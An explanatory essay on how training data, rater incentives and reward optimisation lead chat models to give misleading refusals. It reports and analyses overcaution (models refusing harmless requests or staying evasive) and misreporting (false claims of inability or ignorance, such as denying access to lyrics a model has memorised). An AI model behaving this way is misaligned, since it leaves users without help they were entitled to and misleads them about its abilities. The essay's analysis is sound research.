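# How refusal training data and rater incentives produce misleading refusals in AI models

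## What misleading refusals are and how chat models learn to refuse

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decline some requests. Sometimes they do so because the developer has ruled the request out, as with instructions for building a weapon, and sometimes because they lack a tool or fact needed to answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines refusals as replies that decline an instruction wholly or in part, and sorts them by whether the model should not comply or cannot.

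A *misleading refusal* is a refusal whose wording gives the user a false belief about why the model declined, or about what the model knows or can do. Training is a likely cause, because chat models learn to refuse by imitating example refusals and by adapting to the judgements of raters, people whom developers pay to write or compare replies.

### One request, four replies

Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a famous copyrighted song that the model memorised during training. "I won't reproduce those lyrics, because they're under copyright" is an *honest decline*. The user correctly concludes that the model could produce the text but that a rule prevents it, and can ask for a summary or go to a licensed lyrics site.

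"I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a *bare refusal*, one that gives no reason. The user has to guess whether the reason was copyright, a rude verse, a technical fault, or something improper in the question.

A *false inability claim* is a statement that the model cannot do something it can do, such as "I don't have access to lyrics." The user will probably conclude that the model can't provide lyrics for any song, and may look for a product that has "access". A *false ignorance claim*, such as "I don't know that song," is a statement that the model does not know something it knows. It does narrower damage. The user may decide that the song is obscure or the title is wrong, and retype it.

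Models do hold lyrics in this way. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over songs by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned the lyrics largely verbatim in answer to simple queries. The Munich court essentially upheld the claim on 11 November 2025. It found that the disputed lyrics are "reproducibly contained" in ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists the case as pending at the higher regional court.

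GPT-4o also refuses lyrics requests very consistently. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the words of popular songs in English, Chinese, Korean and French, and GPT-4o declined every time. The test included no German songs, but if GPT-4o had explained a refusal by saying "I don't have access to lyrics", that would have been false for at least the songs in the lawsuit. Chen and colleagues counted refusals without sorting them by the reason given, so their figures don't show which reason GPT-4o gave most often.

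The assumption that the model has memorised the song is important and needs to be checked for each song. In the same test, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, never refused an English song, but it invented about a quarter of the lines it produced for English songs and 89% of those for Chinese songs. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always refused Korean songs, except when the request was in Chinese, where its refusal rate fell to 28%. The overlap between its output and the real lyrics barely changed, so Chen and colleagues infer that it was making the words up. For songs like these, "I don't know the lyrics" may well be true, and the reply about copyright would then overstate what the model remembers.

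### Why "I can't" is not always false

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a paper on comparing the internals of different models, includes a real example of the bare reply. When a user asked for a few lines of Taylor Swift's "Love Story", the model wrote in its reasoning that the text was copyrighted and that policy required a refusal. Its answer began "I'm sorry, but I can't provide that" and offered a summary, but didn't give the user the reason for the refusal. Whether the answer is false depends on what "can't" means here.

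"Can't" means either that someone is unable to do something or that they aren't allowed to. A pharmacist who "can't" hand over antibiotics without a prescription is physically able to, but customers aren't misled because they know roughly what pharmacists can do. Users of a chat model often lack this knowledge, because whether it can open a web page or recall last week's conversation differs from one product to the next.

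The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, often uses "can't" to mean "not allowed to". In the edition of 27 October 2025, the approved answer to a request for lyrics is "Sorry, I can't provide the full lyrics" (OpenAI, 2025). In another example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The approved answer opens with "I can't answer in miles", and few readers would think the model is unable to convert the units. "Sorry, I can't bypass paywalls" is more ambiguous. The example appears under a rule about creators' rights, so "can't" presumably means that the model isn't permitted to, but a user could easily think it lacks the technical ability.

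A refusal is a false inability claim only when its wording clearly denies an ability, as "I don't have access to" or "I'm not able to browse" does, and the model has that ability. When the wording is ambiguous, as "I can't" can be, whether the refusal misleads depends on how users read it.

Classifying refusals by their stated reasons does not show which ones are misleading either. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate refusals that give no reason from those that cite a lack of capacity, the model's own rules, or the wrongness of the request. Their capacity category covers any claimed lack, true or not, so it includes a text-only model that correctly says it cannot make a phone call. In their scheme, citing inability places responsibility on the model, citing policy places it on an outside authority, and citing ethics places it on the user. They suggest that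 this may affect whether users revise what they are doing, distrust the model or rephrase the request, though they did not test users' reactions.

An honest refusal doesn't have to explain itself fully, but it must say truthfully whether the model will not help, cannot help or does not know. Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a passage saying that Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open about the fact that it is not helping. A model that has memorized a song's lyrics can therefore honestly say "I won't do that one", but not "I don't have access to lyrics", however politely it is phrased.

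### Refusing too much, evading, and giving a false reason

Much of the research relevant to misleading refusals was designed to measure something else. A *false refusal*, or over-refusal, is the refusal of a harmless request. Evasion is the failure to address the question, whether or not the model openly declines. A false reason is an untrue explanation for refusing. A reply can have one or more of these properties, and OpenAI's examples of replies that break its rules include some of the combinations.

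In one example, a user asks for estate agents in a Texas town, and the model declines, citing individuals' privacy. This is over-refusal. Privacy is a bad reason, since the agents advertise their numbers, but it may well be the real reason the model declined. In another, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square and gets several sentences on its history as a public space that omit the 1989 massacre. This reply is evasive but contains no refusal. In a third, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI and is told that an assistant made by OpenAI "cannot criticize the company that created me". The request is harmless and the claimed inability is false, so the reply is both a false refusal and a misleading one.

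The fourth combination, in which a model is right to refuse but misstates its reason, gets less attention. If a user asks for a weapon recipe and the model replies "I have no information about chemistry," the refusal is misleading, but a benchmark for harmful requests would score it as a success.

Measurements often combine these things. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had human evaluators label replies to harmless questions that look dangerous, and its instructions defined "refusal" as off-target advice that dwells on risks without addressing the request. That definition is sensible for a study of over-refusal, since the user gets no answer either way. But the measured refusal rate could fall without changing how often models give false reasons.

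A refusal can be misleading without any intent to deceive, because the definition depends on the user's belief and the facts. For example, a model can emit "I don't have access to lyrics" because that sentence followed similar requests in its training examples. Lying is a narrower category, since it requires intent. OpenAI's October 2025 text forbids "intentionally untrue statements" by default and ranks refusing to answer above any kind of lie.

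OpenAI also makes an exception. When both a direct answer and a refusal would reveal protected information, the model should answer as if it did not have the information. In OpenAI's example, a user tries to get the model to confirm that certain chemicals combine into a weapon, and the approved reply is that the model is "not aware of any such applications". OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. A few false claims of ignorance are therefore intended, but this exception doesn't explain the unintended ones.

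### How refusal wording gets into a model

A developer builds a chat model in stages, and refusal wording can enter at each of them.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer trains a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The text probably includes lyrics because, as Chen and colleagues note, people share them widely on social media, forums and lyrics sites. It also contains many kinds of human excuses and, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, chatbot replies that people have posted online.

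*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a pretrained network, which only continues text, to answer requests. Each training example pairs a request with a suitable reply, and training raises the probability of that reply, token by token, given the request. Human annotators or other language models usually write the examples, according to von Recum and colleagues. If the example reply to a lyrics request is "I don't have access to lyrics", the model learns to produce that sentence for such requests, regardless of what it learned in pretraining. The sentence is often a *refusal template*, a fixed or nearly fixed wording that recurs across many examples.

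Next, raters compare. A rater sees two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and the records of these choices make up the *preference data*. In some pipelines another model does the rating. The developer then trains a *reward model* on the records, which gives every reply a numerical score. In the usual recipe the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

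Here r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If raters tend to prefer a soft "I'm not able to" over a blunt "I won't", the reward model will learn to score the soft wording higher, even when it is untrue.

In *reinforcement learning*, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, so a phrase learned from the fine-tuning examples tends to remain unless the reward discourages it. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that trains the chat model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, and raters' tastes influence the chat model this way too. Developers may repeat fine-tuning and preference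 training several times, so the model can pick up a stock phrase in more than one round.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. It can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, a teacher model without web access correctly writes "I can't browse the internet", and a student model trained on its outputs copies the sentence even though it has a browser.

Developers also write guidance on how a refusal should sound, which can reach the model through the example writers, the raters or the reward. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), published with the first Model Spec, gave "I can't help with that" as the ideal response to a request for shoplifting tips. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, reproduces guidance that asks for one sentence with a short apology and a "brief statement of inability to comply". In that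 guidance's own samples, such as "I can't provide extremist content", "can't" means "am not allowed to". But an annotator working fast could follow the same instruction by writing that the model lacks an ability it actually has.

OpenAI has since moved away from that style. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 it changed to "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can, and that in August 2026 it added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

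The wording may also spread beyond the requests it was written for. Anthropic's current understanding, according to *Claude's Constitution*, is that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model sees itself. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, which might teach a model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic presents this as a risk and cites no experiment for it there. If Anthropic is right, a few thousand examples of "I'm not able to" could teach a model something general and false about what it can do.

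### What would show that training is the cause

Say a released model tells a user that it has no access to lyrics. To establish that training produced a misleading refusal, one would need to show that

1. the model has the ability or knowledge in question,
2. it denies having it, in words that mean inability or ignorance and not merely lack of permission, and
3. changing the training changes the denial.

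For a song, a researcher can show that the first condition is met by getting the model to recite the song under another prompt and comparing the result with the real text. A failure to recite it is weaker evidence, because the model may be refusing in another way. Checking the second condition requires reading the replies closely, so counting refusals isn't enough.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a denial can have sources other than training on refusals. It may come from a developer's instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its bot to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4, and the bot complies. A separate filter may also have blocked the reply before the user saw it, as occasionally happened to Chen and colleagues, who scored those blocks as refusals. A clean experiment would fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model on data that differ only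 in how the refusals are worded, then ask both for the same memorised song. If one copy claims to lack access and the other cites copyright, while both can still recite the song under another prompt, the wording of the examples caused the difference. Outsiders can run this experiment on open models but mostly not on the best-known commercial ones, because the post-training datasets remain largely proprietary, as von Recum and colleagues observe.

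## Theory: why demonstrations and ratings cannot check a claim of inability

Without that experiment, we can still work out how the usual training steps should affect a sentence like "I don't have access to lyrics". Three arguments suggest that training will often keep or spread such a sentence even when it is false. First, the person who writes an example reply doesn't know what the model knows. Second, a reward model scores a reply's wording without any record of what the model being trained can do. Third, a sentence that was true of one model can end up in the training data of a more capable one. However, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that most tests push models the opposite way, towards guessing.

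This theory describes what training favours under certain assumptions. We can't use it to work out how often a released model misleads anyone. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it gives that answer reliably under some suitable prompt.

### What the writer knows and what the model knows

In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described the problem with imitation. On his account, fine-tuning mostly teaches a behaviour that draws on facts the network already holds. If an example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", a network that holds that fact learns to state it. If another asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off, and the film never appeared in pretraining, the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the network to make up a title. Wrong answers in the examples can teach it to withhold information. The people who write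 the examples usually can't tell which behaviour they are teaching, because they don't know which facts the network holds.

Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues that learning by imitation ("behavior cloning") causes problems whether the human knows more or less than the model. A model that knows less than the human copies confidence it has no basis for, while one that knows more learns to ignore its extra knowledge and decide as badly as the human did. For example, if using a calculator carries a small penalty, a model that is better at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use the calculator too often. Gao considers this second failure generally less dangerous, but adds that it might make people think the model knows less than it does, as a false claim of ignorance would.

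In an invented example of how the two errors mix, a writer receives 100 factual questions, answers 60 and writes "I don't know" for the other 40. Testing would show that the model knows the answers to 80 of the 100.

| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer answers | 50 | 10 |
| Writer puts "I don't know" | 30 | 10 |

Thirty examples train the model to deny knowledge it has, and ten train it to guess. Although the writer was always honest, three-quarters of the "I don't know" examples are false when the model repeats them.

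What the model learns from these examples depends on which rule fits them best. The rule the developer wants, "answer if you know, otherwise say you don't", fits only 60 of the 100, and so does "always answer". If the gaps in the writer's knowledge have a pattern, a rule based on those gaps can fit more examples than either. For example, a writer who never studied chemistry may produce a model that claims not to know chemistry. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), a short essay that restates Schulman's argument, gives "never answer questions about people" as an example of a crude rule that imitation can teach in place of real abstention. If the gaps have no pattern, the best the model can do is match the frequencies. It will then say "I don't know" to 37.5% of the questions it knows and 50% of the ones it doesn't, so a user learns very little from that reply.

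The data in this example teaches more false ignorance than guessing only because the writer didn't look anything up. A writer with a search engine would answer all 100 questions, and the data would then contain 20 examples that teach the model to guess and none that teach false ignorance. So a careful and honest writer can still teach the wrong behavior, and the writer's method affects which one the model learns.

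Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections in the comments. One reader argued that if fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, training on "Solo" may simply teach it the fact. Another cited a chart in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, in which models trained only by imitation made up facts less often than models also trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that this held only for the largest model. Both objections concern guessing, which later experiments with unfamiliar fine-tuning examples test directly. Neither addresses the "I don't know" examples, which supply no fact. A network that can still produce the answer under another prompt has evidently not lost it.

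The argument fails if someone tests the model before writing the examples. *TruthRL* (2025) draws 256 replies to each training question and changes the target answer to "I don't know" only if every reply is wrong. A perfect test of this kind would correct all 40 bad examples in the invented case. The actual test is lenient, because one correct reply is enough for a question to count as known. A model that answers correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 tries. The test therefore protects well against false claims of ignorance but less well against guessing. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score. It puts three sample questions with answers before each test question, because a model fresh from pretraining can hold a fact but fail to express it reliably.

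Both methods depend on questions with a known right answer. To check "I can't open links" the same way, someone would have to give the model a link and the tools it will have in the finished product, then see whether it can open the link.

### What a reward model scores

Rating should correct some of this. Gao notes that a consistently overconfident or underconfident model earns less reward, so reinforcement learning should push its confidence closer to its actual accuracy. This holds only if the mistake lowers the reward.

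A reward model's score r(x, y) usually depends only on the request x and the reply y. But whether "I'm not able to browse the web" is true depends on the tools of the model that sent it. If two models answer the same request with that sentence and only one of them has a browser, such a reward model gives both the same score.

The rater may be no better placed to check a claim of inability. According to The Decoder, Schulman listed missing information among the sources of error in rating, and described human approval as resting on "what's convincing, what sounds right". The InstructGPT researchers wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they had no way to infer, so they measured whether its statements about the world were true instead. A model's statement about its own abilities is also a factual claim, but a rater can't look it up in a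 reference work.

The Bradley-Terry model, the formula given earlier for raters' choices, shows how large a reward gap a small preference among raters produces. It makes the odds of A over B equal to exp(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), so the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds. Let A be "I'm not able to share lyrics" and B "I won't share those lyrics". If 60% of raters choose A, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405. The gap depends only on how often raters chose A, not on how much better they thought A was or why.

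Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest expected reward, minus β times the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. That penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

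Here π_ref is the fine-tuned model, π is the model after training, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty. With β = 0.1, dividing the gap of 0.405 by β gives 4.05, and exp(4.05) is roughly 58. A model that used A and B equally often before training would use A about 58 times for every B afterwards, or 98% of the time.

This calculation does not depend on whether A is false. If 60% of raters had preferred "I won't", the model would have favored "I won't" by the same 58 to 1. If raters had split evenly, the factor would be 1 and the model would keep the odds it learned from the fine-tuning examples. This kind of training amplifies whichever wording raters prefer, honest or not, and only experiments on raters can show which wording they prefer.

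Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result for any two replies on which raters disagree. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the invented case is at the high end of that range, where the effect is weakest. In their own example, when raters split 80:20 and β is 0.1, the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. They were concerned about models losing minority opinions and variety of style, but training would also suppress the preference of a minority of raters for the blunter, truer refusal.

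The starting odds also matter. If the fine-tuned model uses wording A in 10% of these refusals, the factor of 58 raises that to 87%. It raises 1% to 37%, and one in a million to 58 in a million, which is still too few to notice. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general result about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described). Training increases any behaviour that can be marked as present or absent in a reply exactly when replies with the behaviour have a higher average exp(reward/β) than replies without it. The increase scales with p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting frequency, so it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

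Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The theorem also applies to refusals, because a model's abilities are fixed while its replies are being scored, so each time it denies an ability, the denial is either true or false. The theorem implies that optimisation can amplify false denials but doesn't create the preference for them, which must already be in the reward, so the reward is the place to look. It also shows that averages can mislead, because a few denials with very high scores can make denials more common even if the typical denial scores badly.

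The figure of 58 to 1 is an idealised end point, and it depends on the scale of the rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for instance, rescales the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, rescaling would halve the gap and cut the odds from 58 to about 7.6 to 1. Scale doesn't matter if a system instead uses the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several replies. With four draws and even starting odds, the preferred wording is returned unless all four draws use the other wording, so it appears 15 times out of 16. This holds even if raters preferred it by only 51 to 49, because the selection uses only the order of the scores.

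Gao hopes that reinforcement learning will correct underconfidence, but the KL penalty hinders this too, because it penalizes such corrections at the same rate as any other change in the model's replies. Gao therefore doubts that adjusting the penalty's strength will be enough, and suggests one that penalizes these corrections lightly and all other changes heavily.

A reward model could account for ability even though its formula has no term for what a model can do. A developer usually trains one particular model, so the reward model could learn from the request alone which questions that model tends to get right, provided the labels reflect this. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, built such labels for Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model from Meta. They sampled several of its replies to each arithmetic question. If every reply was correct, they labelled a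 correct answer as better than a refusal. If every reply was wrong, they labelled a refusal as better than a wrong answer. If the replies were mixed, they labelled a correct answer as better than a wrong one.

On questions beyond the model's ability, a reward model trained only on ordinary helpfulness data ranked the refusal above the wrong answer 49.9% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the tested labels raised this to 83.0%. The results on questions within the model's ability bear more directly on false ignorance. On these, the ordinary reward model ranked the refusal above the correct answer about 26% of the time, and adding the tested labels cut this to about 10%.

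The reward model, trained on arithmetic labels, generalised poorly to school maths word problems. It ranked the pairs correctly for only 41.6% of the problems that were beyond the language model. When Xu and colleagues applied the whole method to trivia questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 38.8% to 18.1%, but its correct answers also fell, from 58.9% to 50.1%, compared with the untreated model run without a system prompt. It presumably began refusing some questions it could have answered.

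Claims about missing tools are easier to check in principle. If x includes the developer's instructions and these list the model's tools, both the rater and the reward model can compare the claim with the list, and "I'm not able to browse" can get a lower score when the list includes a browser. Giving the list only to the raters may also work while the product stays the same. The reward model would then learn which denials are false for this product, and would keep scoring them the same way after the tools changed.

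### True statements that go out of date

That last problem is more general. A statement that is true of a teacher model can become false when a student model learns it through distillation, as in the earlier example of "I can't browse the internet" and a student that has a browser. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The teacher described itself correctly, a rater who checked the claim would have approved it, and an audit of the original dataset would find only honest replies. The claim has to be checked again for every model that trains on the text.

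In early 2023, many developers were training open models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. Goldberg argues that because the two models know different facts, the open model will learn to make things up when GPT knew the answer and it doesn't. It may also learn to abstain when it knows the answer and GPT didn't. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted the first effect, saying that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more.

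The more common error should depend on whether the teacher or the student is more capable. Suppose a teacher model correctly answers "I don't know" to 30 of 100 questions. If the student is much weaker and can't answer any of the 30, the copied admissions stay true, and the harm comes from the other 70, which the student learns to answer as confidently as the teacher. If the student is a newer, larger model that can answer 20 of the 30, two-thirds of the copied admissions are false. Small copies of a leading model should therefore tend to give confident wrong answers. A developer who reuses old replies to train a stronger successor should expect more false claims of inability.

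For tools, the argument rests on the definition of a false inability claim, not on an experiment. It holds only if the copied sentence survives filtering and later training, and the new model has an ability that the old one lacked. It fails if the developer removes self-descriptions from copied data or rewrites them to depend on the tools listed in the instructions. It also fails for refusals that make no claim about ability, such as "I won't reproduce those lyrics", which remains honest in a more capable model as long as the policy stands.

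### Tests that reward guessing

Besides understating their abilities, models can overstate what they know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this failure in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented facts first to pretraining. A model that has learned the patterns of a large body of text well will assign some probability to false statements that look just like true ones. The paper's main theorem is, roughly, that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether statements are valid, minus some correction terms. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once,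 a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

In principle, later training could remove these errors entirely by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better however small p is. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks will get models that guess.

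They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, adds that t could change with the context.

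The theory barely covers false ignorance, because it always counts "I don't know" as a valid reply, even when that reply lowers the model's score. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that said nothing else would make no errors in this framework. They also exclude errors that can't be judged from the request and the reply alone. Their example is a question about "phones" from a user who meant landlines. A claim such as "I can't open that file" is similarly hard to judge, because its truth depends on what the model can do.

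Penalties for wrong answers can also bring back false claims of ignorance. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same kind of scoring as a training reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, a model that is 85% likely to be right would lose half a point on average by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know" even though it would usually be right. One of the paper's training prompts also tells the model to say "I don't know" if it isn't confident, if the problem seems too complex, or if it can't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. A user couldn't tell from that reply that the model had only reached the token limit.

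*BAPO* (2026), a study of models that search for information, found both pressures in the same setting. Rewarding only correct answers made the models worse at recognizing when to admit ignorance. The researchers then tried giving 0.5 points for "I don't know" whenever a batch of attempts at a question contained no correct answer. The model began to default to "I don't know" on hard problems, and its accuracy improved less than when only correct answers were rewarded. The scoring helps explain this, because a model that always abstains never produces a correct answer and so always receives the half point. Abstaining therefore scores higher on average than trying on any question the model would get right less than half the time.

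### Which requests each pressure affects

These pressures needn't cancel out, because they act on different requests. The pressure to guess should be stronger on short factual questions, mathematics and anything else that developers mark automatically for correctness, since a model that denies knowing something it knows gets no credit. The same should apply to some tool use. SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks, tests whether a model can repair real software by running tests on the repair, so a model that replies "I can't edit files" scores nothing. Training on tasks like that should gradually eliminate the reply.

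False denials should last longer where no benchmark rewards correct answers. This includes questions about the model itself, such as whether it can remember last week's conversation, but the most important case is probably requests that the developer wants refused. When a user asks for copyrighted lyrics, no benchmark gives the model a point for reciting them, and a grader that checks only whether the model refused will give "I won't" and "I don't have access to lyrics" the same mark. The wording then depends on the fine-tuning examples, the raters' tastes and whatever text the developer copied from older models. The same model could therefore make up a stranger's birthday and also deny having a song that it can recite.

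## What AI companies report about their instructions to raters

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of models that hedged, evaded questions or refused too much, and both traced the problem to what they had asked raters to do. The companies ran the process and saw data that outsiders haven't, so their explanations deserve some weight. But the companies rarely tested these explanations. Only one account, from 2024, reports the result of correcting the suspected fault in the raters' data and retraining the model. That fault had caused the model to refuse harmless requests, not to give false reasons for refusing.

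The accounts from before 2025 describe models that are now obsolete. They are useful mainly as a history of how the early style of refusal developed.

### InstructGPT and the reward for humility

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors wrote example replies and ranked between four and nine model replies to each prompt. OpenAI chose people who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better, and who wrote good replies to delicate requests.

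The finished InstructGPT model hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome. It listed factors such as the size and weight of the ball, then said the pumpkin would probably break, fall over or be obliterated. This reply comes close to a false ignorance claim, because it also contains the answer.

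The researchers wrote that they suspected their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honestly admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may therefore have favoured replies that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to favour them too. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't train a second model on ratings collected without the instruction, so they couldn't say how much of the hedging it caused.

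The wording of the instruction isn't public either. The excerpts OpenAI published come from the final evaluations, when raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first. During training, they had put helpfulness first. The excerpts discourage one kind of hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should correct the false premise and not say "It's not totally clear".

OpenAI hadn't yet trained InstructGPT to refuse, so its hedging shows that a model can learn to understate what it knows without refusal training. The researchers planned to try refusal training later and warned that a model might generalise too far and refuse innocuous requests.

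For each reply, raters could also tick boxes for invented information, bad advice, moral judgement and several other faults, but they had no specific box for a false claim about the model's own abilities. One of OpenAI's sample requests was to look up "cowboy" on Google. InstructGPT had no browser, so "I can't search the web" would have been an honest reply, but a rater would have needed to know that the model had no browser to judge it correctly.

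### Anthropic's raters chose the worse reply

Anthropic collected its first large set of ratings in a way that taught its model what to avoid but not how to decline well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks. In the first, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the second, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, because the conversation continued from whichever reply they picked and Anthropic wanted them to explore the model's weaknesses fully. The first task produced about 118,000 comparisons and the second about 44,000.

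Training treated the reply that the red-teamer rejected as the better one. Suppose a red-teamer asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model gives two replies, one with hacking tips and one that says "I can't answer that." If the red-teamer picks the tips, the reward model learns to score "I can't answer that" higher, whether or not the red-teamer liked the refusal or thought about its wording.

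Comparing two refusals would have taught the model more about how to word a refusal, but workers had no clear way to choose the worse reply when neither was harmful. Anthropic also discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference, which probably removed many pairs of refusals. The data could therefore teach the model to refuse without teaching it to prefer refusals that give the true reason.

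Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model could score very well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising a harmful request and saying "I can't answer that". The researchers would have preferred it to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why the request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but the data contained few examples of this.

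The training also penalized the model only weakly for drifting from the starting model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, at least ten times smaller than the usual range that Slocum and colleagues report. A stock refusal that scored slightly higher than other responses could therefore become much more common than they were.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This supports their view that the balance was wrong, but it doesn't test their explanation about the missing good refusals, because the red-teaming comparisons stayed the same. They recommended that other developers ask raters to choose the best reply instead.

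Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which the researchers call one of the simplest lies to expose. A worker who doesn't click a link is unlikely to check whether a model really lacks access to song lyrics.

One test by Bai and colleagues shows how hard it is, even for researchers, to label a claim of ignorance. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply says "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer" and suggests Google. The other gives a confident explanation with errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). Anthropic's reward model scored the second reply much higher, and the researchers count this as a failure of honesty.

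The reward model was wrong to favour the errors. But people wrote both replies, and Anthropic's largest model could probably have explained at least the basics of an American election. If so, the reply the researchers labelled honest would have been a false claim of ignorance coming from their own model.

### A new instruction that changed the scores

Anthropic's next account put more of the blame on raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. In their introduction, they say this happened because crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness. Later they are less certain, writing that simply asking workers to choose the more harmless reply "likely" produced data favouring evasion. They add in a footnote that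 asking for the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

If raters liked evasive replies, a developer would need to change its instructions to raters or find other raters. If raters chose them only because the alternative was harmful, the developer would need to show raters better refusals. Anthropic didn't run an experiment that distinguished between these explanations.

Anthropic gave raters a new instruction that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained the harm over the one that evaded the question. But this applied only to the tests that compared finished models. Anthropic had collected the human ratings used for training before it gave this instruction, so the instruction didn't affect how the models behaved.

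Anthropic used Elo scores, which rank models by how often people prefer one to another. The earlier work had found a wide gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless. The gap was much smaller under the new instruction. The second model's harmlessness score even fell later in training. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because the model was becoming more evasive and raters now penalised evasiveness.

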